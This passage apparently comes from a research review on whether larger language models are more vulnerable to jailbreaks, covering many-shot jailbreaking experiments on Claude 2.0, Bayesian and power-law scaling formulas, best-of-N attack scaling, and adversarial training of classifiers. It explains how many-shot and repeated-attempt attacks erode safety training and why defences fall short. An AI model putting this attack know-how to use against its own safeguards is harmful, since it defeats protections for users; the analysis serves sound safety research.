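The two studies agree more closely on how much a system prompt can change each model's behavior. Moving the persona from the user's message to the system prompt raised the persona's success rate by 53 points on GPT-4 and by 22 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate had less room to rise on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the difference fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4 follows misleading instructions more precisely. GPT-4's stronger training against dangerous requests may have outweighed this tendency in one study but not in the other.

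### How examples shift the odds

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a quantitative theory for attacks that use examples. It treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which a model starts with a probability for each task it might be facing and updates those probabilities as it reads examples.

For a jailbreak, suppose there are only two possibilities, a harmful mode in which the model complies with harmful requests and a safe mode in which it refuses. Before any examples, the harmful mode has low prior odds. Each shot shows an assistant complying, which is more probable in the harmful mode (P₊) than in the safe mode (P₋). By Bayes' rule, the shot multiplies the odds by P₊/P₋. As a shot may count for more or less than one full update, the formula includes an efficiency K. After n shots,

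odds of the harmful mode = prior odds × (P₊/P₋)^(K × n).

The probability of a harmful answer is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the current probability of each mode. The two modes are equally likely when

n = ln(1/prior odds) ÷ (K × ln(P₊/P₋)).

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They give the probability of the harmful mode for three imaginary models.

| Shots | Prior odds 1 in 1,000, factor 1.5 per shot | Prior odds 1 in a million, factor 1.5 | Prior odds 1 in a million, factor 2.25 |
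|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 50% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 25 | 96% | 2.5% | 99.8% |
| 34 | 99.9% | 49% | over 99.99% |

If the prior odds of the harmful mode are 1 in 1,000 and each shot multiplies them by 1.5, the odds are about even after 17 shots, since 1.5^17 is 985. Safety training that cuts the prior odds to 1 in a million makes the harmful mode a thousand times less likely when there are no examples, but it only doubles the number of shots needed, to 34. If the model also learns twice as much per shot, K doubles, the factor becomes 1.5², or 2.25, and the attacker needs 17 shots again.

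If larger models learn more from each example, they could be safer on ordinary requests and more vulnerable to long prompts. But the formula doesn't include size. A larger model might have lower prior odds, a higher K or both, and the theory doesn't predict which difference would matter more. It also assumes that every shot provides the same amount of evidence, which is at best true on average.

### Testing the Bayesian formula

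Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data, for which they knew the right answers. The data came from five random processes, each producing sequences of symbols with its own statistics. They trained small transformers, with 8 to 114 million parameters, on an equal mix of the five, with the same amount of computation for each model. The models with at least three layers learned in context, and their fitted priors were roughly equal across the five processes, as they should have been given the equal mix.

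The team then fine-tuned each model on only one process, as a simple stand-in for safety training that favours one behaviour and suppresses the others. With enough fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened.

If real safety training works the same way, developers would need more of it for larger models. But even the largest of these transformers is thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, which the paper also tests. The training set-up also affects the result. When all the models instead made the same number of passes through the data, the smaller ones were undertrained, which according to the paper exaggerated the effects of scale.

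Direct preference optimisation, another kind of fine-tuning, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It changed the models' knowledge of all the processes, including the favoured one, and every formula fitted the results less well as training went on.

*Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to harmful training data. So the results from the small transformers don't show that larger models' behaviour is generally harder to change through fine-tuning.

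Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, using harmful requests and three personality tests, including one for psychopathy. Tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but both versions moved towards it when given enough examples in the prompt. They conclude that tuning changes the prior but leaves the model's knowledge of the behaviour intact.

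Its own fitted values are less clear. On harmful requests, K rose from 0.015 to 0.035 after tuning, which suggests faster learning per shot. But P₊ also fell, from 0.85 to 0.39, so tuning changed more than the prior. On the personality tests, K fell to between 24% and 42% of its original value. The effect of each shot depends on P₊, P₋ and K together, so the higher K on harmful requests does not prove that each shot moved the tuned model further.

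Finally, the team fitted the formula to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using the harmful requests, the personality tests and two reasoning benchmarks. For the harmful requests, they measured the probability that a model opened with a compliant phrase, not that it gave a complete harmful answer.

| Formula | Average error, as a fraction of the average probability |
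|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 |
| Power law | 0.168 |

Rival formulas fit about as well as the Bayesian one, including the power law that Anil and colleagues used for many-shot attacks, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The best argument for their formula is that its terms have a meaning. It also predicted better on the artificial data. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest, the Bayesian formula's error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law.

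All four formulas were least accurate on the harmful requests, which matter most here. Errors on these requests ranged from 0.19 to 1.2 depending on the model, while no other task had an error above about 0.19. This may be partly because harmful openings were rare, which inflates an error measured relative to their average probability. Even so, the formula is a better guide to the general shape of an attack than to how many shots would break a given model.

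### Why size might increase learning from examples

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) suggest why larger models might respond more to examples in the prompt. Earlier experiments had found that errors in the examples could harm larger models more than smaller ones. The team studied this in models simple enough to solve exactly.

One theory comes from a paper that analyzes a single-layer transformer predicting a number from inputs that vary along many directions. The model's size is the number of directions it can use. The best small model uses only the directions in which the inputs vary most. A larger one also uses directions in which they vary less, so it captures more information but more noise too. When the examples in the prompt contain errors, the larger model's predictions can lose more accuracy. The paper derives a similar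 result for a two-layer transformer, and its preliminary experiments on Llama models are consistent with the theory.

However, the harmful examples in a jailbreak consistently show the same behaviour, unlike random errors. A model that responds to fainter patterns might pick up that behaviour sooner, but it might also be better at detecting that the prompt is an attack. The theory makes it plausible that larger models are more sensitive to their context, but it does not show that this sensitivity favours the attacker.

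### Behaviours that a long enough prompt can bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training can make a model safe against every prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight w, and a well-behaved one. The quantity d measures how strongly a typical sentence from the bad component indicates that it came from that component. On average, each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the bad component's odds by at least e^d.

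The paper scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Its main theorem is that some prompt can push the model's expected score to within ε of the bad component's upper limit, or below it. The length that guarantees this, in sentences, is

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ d.

As in the Bayesian formula, making the bad component rarer lengthens the attack only logarithmically. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. The bad component therefore starts with a weight of at most about 1 in 66 million, yet dividing ln(1/w) by d gives only about one to six sentences to make the two components equal in weight. In a test on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, about three sentences turned an agreeable model disagreeable.

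Some common protections make the attack longer but do not prevent it. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the required length in proportion to its own length, and in the experiment it delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also increase the required length. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/d sentences.

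The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The bad component must have some initial weight, so the result does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. The component must also stay bad whatever text comes before it, and remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt gets. If that difference faded, the required prompt length could grow faster.

The proof also builds its prompt from text produced by the bad component, which a real attacker cannot isolate. Wolf and colleagues reply that a model fine-tuned to behave badly can replace it, as it did in their tests. They also report that a few sentences were enough in practice, in answer to the worry that the guaranteed prompts might be too long to matter. They accept that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model.

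The theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, not that the model will give a complete and useful answer to a dangerous request. The experiments were about agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not dangerous requests. The result also applies only to the model itself, so a separate filter might still block the answer.

The theorem has no term for model size, so it would support the claim that larger models are easier to mislead only if d or w grew with size. Wolf and colleagues' estimate of d was five times as high for a chat model as for a pretrained one, so they conjecture that RLHF raises d while lowering w. If so, safety training would make each sentence of an attack more effective, whatever the model's size. The values of K that Arora and colleagues found for harmful requests point in the same direction, but those for the personality tests point the other way.

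### More attempts or a larger model

Attackers can also repeat a request until an attempt succeeds. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) starts from the probability p that a model answers a given request safely. The model stays safe through k independent attempts with probability p^k, and averaging this over all requests gives the share of requests that have not yet produced an unsafe answer.

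How fast the share of unbroken requests falls with the number of attempts, k, depends on the requests the model handles best. If the model is almost perfectly safe on some requests, the share eventually falls as a power of k. With an exponent of one half, for example, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the share. If every request has at least a 5% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, the share falls exponentially, and at most 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of requests would remain unbroken after 100 attempts.

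Halder and colleagues observed the slow pattern without an attack and the fast one when they used a strong attack on a weaker model. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the apparent change to exponential growth could result from using a finite set of test requests.

In either case, the curve describes more attempts on one model, not the same attack on larger models. The researchers compared a strong model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, with Llama 3.2 3B. Under attack, the strong model kept to the slow pattern, while Llama failed much faster. This is the opposite of what the argument about size predicts, but the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports qualitatively consistent behaviour in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

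If researchers attack larger models more times than smaller ones, the larger models could wrongly appear more vulnerable. Unequal numbers of attempts distort comparisons between attacks in the same way. Single attempts can also hide real differences. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that models can fail rapidly when an attacker makes many attempts, even if they look robust in standard tests.

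## The many-shot jailbreaking experiments across model sizes

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested whether larger models respond more strongly to harmful examples in a prompt, a question that theory does not settle. They used models of different sizes from Anthropic's Claude 2.0 family, as part of a wider study of many-shot jailbreaking.

The attack became practical when models could read longer prompts. At the start of 2023, a typical model could read about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some could read a million or more, which left room for hundreds of shots. The standard form of the attack requires access to the model through a programming interface, because chat services such as ChatGPT do not let users insert made-up earlier replies.

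### Success rates on five models

The researchers tested the attack with harmful requests in four categories, yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy or narcissism, and 568 ordinary questions, for which the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user. For the harmful requests, a classifier built on Claude 2.0 judged whether the model had refused, and it matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples.

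The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to the requests.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18% | 8.2% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anil and colleagues summarise their results on Claude 2.0 as no effect at 5 shots and a consistent effect at 256. The table supports the claim about short prompts, since 0.4% is one answer in 256. But at 205 shots, when the prompts were almost 70,000 tokens long, the model still refused most requests about violence and hate, although the success rate was still rising in all four categories. Insults were easier to obtain, with success passing 50% at about 8 shots and 90% at 256.

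The team gave the psychopathy questions to five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. About 128 shots were enough for all of them to give the psychopathic answer almost every time. Mistral has a tenth as many parameters as Llama 2, so with enough examples the attack worked as well on a small model as on a large one. But answering "yes" to a personality question doesn't help anyone commit a crime, and a model may change its answers to such questions more readily than it would explain how to commit one.

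Other members of the team repeated the main experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best earlier attack that the benchmark's developers had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers. On all three kinds of test, its average followed the same formula:

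negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, and K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, enough shots make the harmful answer almost certain. If K is 0.7, the probability of a one-word answer never rises much above 50%, however long the prompt.

The intercept C sets how far above the floor the curve starts, so the negative log-likelihood with one shot is C + K. The paper treats C as a measure of how improbable the harmful answer is with no shots, but this is only approximate, because the formula gives infinity when n is zero.

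The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the part above the floor by 2^(−α). If α is 0.5, doubling the shots removes 29% of that part and quadrupling them removes half. Going from 4 shots to 8 removes the same percentage as going from 128 to 256. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and α is its steepness.

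An appendix to the paper proposes a "bounded" version, C × (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K. The extra constant n_c is roughly the number of shots at which the curve starts to bend downwards. This version is finite at zero shots, and it fitted the psychopathy results well even when the prompt contained only a few examples.

For long answers, the formula describes an attack's trend much better than how often the attack succeeds, because it applies to only one exact wording of an answer. On the harmful requests, whole answers scored roughly between 400 and 560 for prompts with 1 to 64 shots, yet with 64 shots Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer in some wording to between 14% and 37% of the requests.

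The researchers then fitted the formula to results from six harmless benchmarks, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense, using the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0. Accuracy on these tasks depends on learning from correct examples in the prompt, and the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers again followed a power law. Anil and colleagues see this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning rely on related mechanisms. If both use the same circuits, developers may find it hard to block the attack without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

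However, a shared formula is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Arora and colleagues point out that power laws describe language models' behaviour in many settings, and the Bayesian formula fits learning from examples about as well as a power law does.

### A toy model of attention

The paper also shows how a power law could arise inside a transformer, the type of network behind these language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier text to the place where they are predicting the next token. The toy model has three stages:

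1. The early layers condense each shot into a summary, which is a list of numbers.
2. A single attention component averages the summaries, giving each the same weight.
3. The remaining layers combine this average with the final question to produce an answer.

If the n shots are a random sample of possible examples, their average differs from the average over all possible examples by an amount that typically shrinks as 1/√n. Small errors in opposite directions cancel out in the expected success rate, leaving a gap that depends on the squared size of the errors and so shrinks as 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, and quadrupling the number of shots reduces the gap to a quarter of its size.

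A second process gives the same exponent. Attention components usually give some weight to a start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the task. As the number of shots, n, grows, the marker's share of the attention shrinks roughly as 1/n.

The toy model's derivation has no term for model size and gives every model an exponent of 1, so it cannot explain why a larger model would learn faster from the same examples. Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models work this way. Arora and colleagues argue that they do not, because the toy model predicts a curve that levels off only at high numbers of shots, while formulas that level off at both low and high numbers fit real models better. Most of those differences in fit were not statistically significant, so this objection isn't decisive.

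### The comparison of sizes

To compare sizes, the team attacked five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled "tiny", "small", "medium", "large" and "huge", and fitted a separate power law to each model's results. All five had gone through pretraining and then reinforcement learning. The paper does not give their parameter counts.

Larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. They also had larger exponents, which Anil and colleagues describe as faster in-context learning "on many tasks". From this, the researchers conclude that larger models "might be even more susceptible" to the attack. In Anthropic's summary of the research, they suggest that in-context learning would explain the result, since larger models tend to be better at it, at least on some tasks.

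This is nearly the experiment needed to test the argument about size, since the models come from one developer and one family. But the published evidence is limited. The paper gives neither the fitted exponents nor success rates for each size. It omits error bars on the grounds that trends across several datasets are more informative than precise results on one. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the models, code and data belong to Anthropic.

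It is also unclear how much of the comparison concerns dangerous requests. The main graph of results by model size shows negative log-likelihoods of about 0.1 to 1, or probabilities of about 90% to 37%. Only very short answers could have values that low, so the data probably come from the yes-or-no personality questions. The paper refers readers to an appendix for results by size on the insults test, but the graphs there cover psychopathy and two harmless benchmarks.

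### Where two curves cross

A larger exponent does not make a model more vulnerable at every prompt length. Suppose that a small model has C = 10 and α = 0.5, a large one has C = 20 and α = 0.6, and K is zero for both. These numbers are invented. The curves cross where

10 × n^(−0.5) = 20 × n^(−0.6),

which simplifies to n^0.1 = 2, so n is 2^10, or 1,024 shots. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of a one-word harmful answer and the corresponding probability.

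| Shots | Small model: negative log-likelihood | Small model: probability | Large model: negative log-likelihood | Large model: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.005% | 20.00 | 0.0000002% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 8.2% | 3.79 | 2.3% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% | 1.65 | 19% |
| 256 | 0.63 | 54% | 0.72 | 49% |
| 1,024 | 0.31 | 73% | 0.31 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 86% | 0.14 | 87% |

The large model is safer below 1,024 shots and more vulnerable above that. At 16 shots the small model is almost four times as likely as the large one to give the harmful answer, but at 4,096 shots the large model's rate is higher by less than two percentage points. Both models already give the harmful answer most of the time when the curves cross, so the difference in exponents has little effect beyond that point.

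The number of shots at which the curves cross depends heavily on the difference between their exponents. It equals the ratio of the two intercepts raised to the power 1/(difference in exponents). With a ratio of 2, the curves cross at 1,024 shots if the exponents differ by 0.1, at 32 if they differ by 0.2, and at more than a million if they differ by 0.05. A small error in a fitted exponent could move the crossing from a prompt that anyone could send to one too long for any current model to read. The missing error bars are therefore a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the fitted curves to predict which model will be safer.

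In the Claude 2.0 family, the larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability, so any crossing must usually have come before that point. The paper does not give the numbers needed to say where.

### A joint law that gives every size the same exponent

The same appendix contains results that fit poorly with the claim that larger models learn faster from examples. They come from an older line of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters. For these, Anil and colleagues tried a single formula covering both the number of shots n and the number of parameters N:

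negative log-likelihood = C_n × (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N × (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first part falls as the prompt gets longer. The second part, which replaces K, falls as the model gets larger, so size now determines the floor. The exponent for shots, α_n, is the same for every model, so if this formula is right, a larger model starts out better but gains no more from each additional example than a smaller one.

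The formula accurately fitted the results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions, which test the only undesirable behaviour that the appendix compares across model sizes. The harmless benchmarks therefore support an exponent that does not depend on model size, but the psychopathy results do not rule out one that increases with size.

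Under the joint law, a larger model could also seem to learn faster than a smaller one when it doesn't. Suppose that extra shots lower the first part of the formula from 8 to 4 in two models, and that the floor is 6 for the small model and 2 for the large one. The total then falls by 29% for the small model (from 14 to 10) and by 40% for the large one (from 10 to 6). On a graph with logarithmic scales, the large model's curve is steeper even though both models gained the same amount from the examples. Fitting the floor, K, separately for each model should remove this false difference, but K and α are hard to estimate separately when the data cover a limited range of shots.

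*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) later fitted another joint law to 12 models based on Llama 2. The law predicts performance on arithmetic, common sense and translation from prompt length and training compute. The first few examples in the prompt helped a lot, and later ones added little. The fit supports describing both factors in one formula, but the tasks were harmless and training compute is not the same as model size.

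### What a lower negative log-likelihood shows

Larger models generally predict text better, so they assign a higher probability to most passages that people or other models have written, including harmful ones. A larger model can therefore have a lower negative log-likelihood on a harmful answer simply because it predicts the wording better once the answer has begun, without being any more likely to begin it.

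Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, observed a gap of this kind. As they added shots to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers fell steadily, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. They therefore used success rates in all their main experiments.

The exponent α is better evidence than the level of the curve. If a larger model scored 20% lower at every number of shots because it predicted all text better, C and K would each be 20% lower and α would not change. A larger α means the examples themselves have a growing effect. The objection about wording is also weaker for yes-or-no questions, which have hardly any wording to predict. The size comparison probably relied on those questions.

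Even so, a larger exponent on personality questions does not establish a higher rate of dangerous answers. A larger model could learn the pattern of answering "yes" faster than a smaller one and still be better at noticing that a request about weapons is different. The comparison also covers only one developer's models, from 2023. Anthropic may have given all five the same safety training, but the paper does not state this. Arora and colleagues found that larger transformers needed more fine-tuning before it changed their priors. If that holds for models like Claude, the same training could have left the larger ones less protected, and the result would partly reflect training.

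I think the comparison is moderate evidence that larger models in that family responded faster to harmful examples, but weak evidence that larger models in general give more harmful answers under realistic attacks.

### Training raised the intercept but not the exponent

Anil and colleagues also used the power law to study defences, tracking how it changed as models went through ordinary fine-tuning, first on written examples and then with reinforcement learning. Both stages made harmful answers much less probable with few shots, which raised the intercept. But the exponent did not fall, so additional shots weakened the protection as fast as before.

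Reinforcement learning can also change how widely a model spreads probability over its possible answers, which might have raised the intercept without making the model safer. To check this, the team varied the setting that controls this spread in Claude 2.0. The best setting lowered the intercept only slightly, whereas reinforcement learning had raised it a lot, so a change in the spread was probably not the main cause of the rise.

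They then trained models specifically against the attack. The fine-tuning data contained prompts with up to 10 harmful or harmless examples, always followed by a harmless answer. They tested the trained models on prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again and the exponent barely changed. When the examples in the prompt were harmless, the curve became flat because the model was already giving harmless answers. So the training taught the model to answer harmlessly, but it didn't stop the model from learning to answer harmfully from harmful examples.

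Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family gave a similar result. Training used prompts with up to 10 harmful shots and penalised the model when it complied. Devoting as much as half of the training prompts to such attacks made no qualitative difference. None of the training methods noticeably raised the floor K, though a higher floor would have limited the attack at any length.

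A higher intercept helps less when the exponent is larger. When K is zero, the number of shots needed to reach a given negative log-likelihood L is (C/L)^(1/α). In the invented example, the small model reaches a 50% chance of a harmful answer at about 208 shots and the large one at about 271. If training doubles both intercepts, the small model reaches it at about 833 shots, four times as many, and the large one at about 861, 3.2 times as many. If exponents do grow with size, the same proportional increase in the intercept protects a larger model less.

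Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a deployed model with a limited prompt length. But they object that other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again, so the attack needs far fewer shots. Limiting the prompt length would stop the attack outright, but users would lose the benefit of long inputs.

### A written warning worked best

The team also tried two defences that change the prompt without changing the model. One placed 20 examples of Claude 2.0 refusing harmful requests before the attack. The other placed a warning before and after the attack, telling the model that the question might be an attempt to trick it and that it was free to refuse.

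With 205 harmful shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusal examples and 2% with the warning. The warning also kept success low at every shorter length tested. According to the paper's main text, these figures are for requests about deception, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is closer to the 59% average across the four categories in the earlier undefended test at 205 shots than to the 73% for deception.

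The warning worked, so the harmful examples had not removed the model's ability to recognise and refuse a harmful request. With the same parameters and the same 205 examples, adding a few sentences restored the refusals. This is a clear case of instruction-conditional harmlessness, and it supports the idea that part of a model's safety depends on following instructions.

It also weakens the inference that better instruction following makes a model more vulnerable. A model that follows instructions well can also follow the warning, and if larger models do this better, a warning might protect them more than it protects small ones. The team tested the warning only on Claude 2.0, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happens. If it does, a larger exponent measured without a warning would overstate the danger of using a larger model with a warning.

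Developers can add such a warning automatically, so users cannot delete it, but other text may still outweigh it. Anil and colleagues did not test the warning against attackers who wrote their prompts to counter it. They also did not measure how often it makes a model refuse legitimate requests, leaving that to later work.

The comparison also doesn't prove that instructions protect better than examples. The harmful examples outnumbered the refusals by about ten to one, and the refusals came only at the start of the prompt, while the warning appeared at both the start and the end. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a single safety example substantially reduces attack success when it comes at the end. The warning's position may therefore have mattered as much as the fact that it was an instruction.

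### Later comparisons of size

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the size comparison on models that differ only in size. Recent evidence for the effect of adding shots is stronger. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which extends many-shot attacks to models that process more than text, attack success increased with the number of harmful examples in every model tested.

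The closest replication is by Kim and colleagues, who tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three Llama models on 50 harmful requests. They repeated each test with the examples in five different orders. The table gives the attack's success rates with a neutral instruction at the start of the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | 256 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0% | 22% |
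| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 4% | 78% |

At 512 shots, the largest Qwen model was by far the safest of its family, while the largest Llama model was the only one of the three Llama models that failed. These results don't support a general rule that larger models are either more or less vulnerable to many-shot attacks.

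Neither trend isolates the effect of model size. The Llama models come from two releases, and safety training may differ between sizes even within one release. Meta had also reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the zeros for the 8-billion-parameter version may show that this training worked up to the longest prompt tested. If so, it is odd that the 70-billion-parameter version failed.

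The sudden jumps are also hard to reconcile with a smooth power law. Most of these models refused almost everything at 256 shots, and the failures appeared when 512 shots filled nearly all of the 128,000 tokens the models could read. Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the prompt matters more than the number or content of the examples. Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of each model's prompt capacity because many models deteriorated there. The results at 512 shots may therefore reflect which models cope badly with a full prompt more than which ones learn fastest from harmful examples.

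*Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) compares model sizes using a different attack that also manipulates the conversation the model sees. The attack succeeded more often on larger models in most families tested, but in Llama 3 the larger model resisted better. The paper assumes that developers give all models in a family the same safety training, but then suggests that the larger Llama 3 model may have had newer safety data. If that can explain the Llama 3 result, differences in training could also explain part of the trend in the other families.

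*PANDAS* (2025), another study of many-shot attacks, tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, citing earlier evidence that an attack's effectiveness is stable within a model family and varies much more between families. That evidence would count against a strong effect of size, but it comes from attacks in general. Because *PANDAS* tested models of only one size, it cannot show whether the same pattern holds for prompts with hundreds of examples.

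## Other experiments that compare model sizes under one training recipe

Released models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded twice as often on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but this may reflect the two companies' training more than size. The cleanest way to test the effect of size is to train models of several sizes with the same recipe. If the larger models then fail more often under the same attacks, the cause is either chance or something that changes with size, such as how much a model learns from each example.

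Few researchers have run this test, largely because training is expensive. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which pretraining each 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100, a chip used to train AI. A large company can afford to train a series of such models, as Anthropic did for its comparison of many-shot jailbreaking, but it may not publish their sizes. Other researchers depend on the few model families whose developers have released many sizes.

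### Classifiers of many sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared model sizes within two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, and the team's versions of them had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, suit this comparison less well because their developer has not released the training data, and the team estimates that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion.

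Most of the experiments used the models as classifiers. The researchers replaced each model's output layer so that it chose between two labels, then fine-tuned it separately for each of six tasks. The tasks were to spot spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. The attacks added a short, usually meaningless string to the prompt to make the model change its answer. The researchers counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary errors did not count as successful attacks.

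Before any training against attacks, size had no consistent effect. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost always against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and size made no difference on word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

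The password and word-length tasks come closest to testing whether a model follows its instructions. Their prompts included an instruction to ignore everything after a certain point, and the attack string came after that point. If larger models followed this instruction better, extra effort should have helped an attacker less against them. But with the strongest attack, extra effort helped about equally at every size. Pythia models have no instruction tuning, though, so this result is only weak evidence about instruction-tuned models.

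### Training against the attacks

Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the attacked examples to its training data and train it again. Each round used 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

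Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but they needed more computation. The computation used in training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model ten times as large uses the same computation only if it needs a tenth of the examples. The larger models' savings in examples were smaller than that. The larger model is therefore easier to defend when good examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them, while the smaller one is easier to defend when computation is scarce.

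The researchers also tested whether the training protected the models against attacks it had not included. In one test, they moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No size was reliably protected when the string came at the start. In another test, the researchers trained the models only against random strings and then used the strongest attack on them. Here the small models improved more than the large ones, and attack success against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%.

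The result for moved strings bears on mismatched generalization, because Wei and colleagues worried in 2023 that as a model grew, its abilities would extend further than its safety training. In this experiment, the effects of the training also extended further in larger models, at least when the attack changed only slightly. Moving a string is a much smaller change than putting a request in an encoding that only the larger model can read, so the experiment does not remove the worry.

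### The balance between attack and defence

To compare the two sides, the team measured how much computation an attacker needed per input to succeed 2% of the time, and how that amount grew as the defender spent more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relation is roughly a straight line with slope s, so

attack cost ∝ (defence cost)^s.

A slope of 1 would mean that the attack success rate stays the same when both sides double their resources. The measured slopes were below 1 at every model size, which favours the attacker. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who used four times the resources would only double what the attacker needs to keep the same success rate. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

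But the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so the attacker's advantage shrank as size grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They extrapolate from models with at most 11.6 billion parameters and from one kind of defence. The two amounts of compute are also not directly comparable, because the defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments spends compute again on every input.

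### From classifiers to chat models

The classification results apply directly to the filters that companies put around chat models, since many of these filters are also classifiers. They apply less well to the chat models themselves, because a classifier only picks a label and has no helpful answer that could compete with a safe one. The attack strings also don't work by giving persuasive instructions or examples, which larger models are supposed to follow too well.

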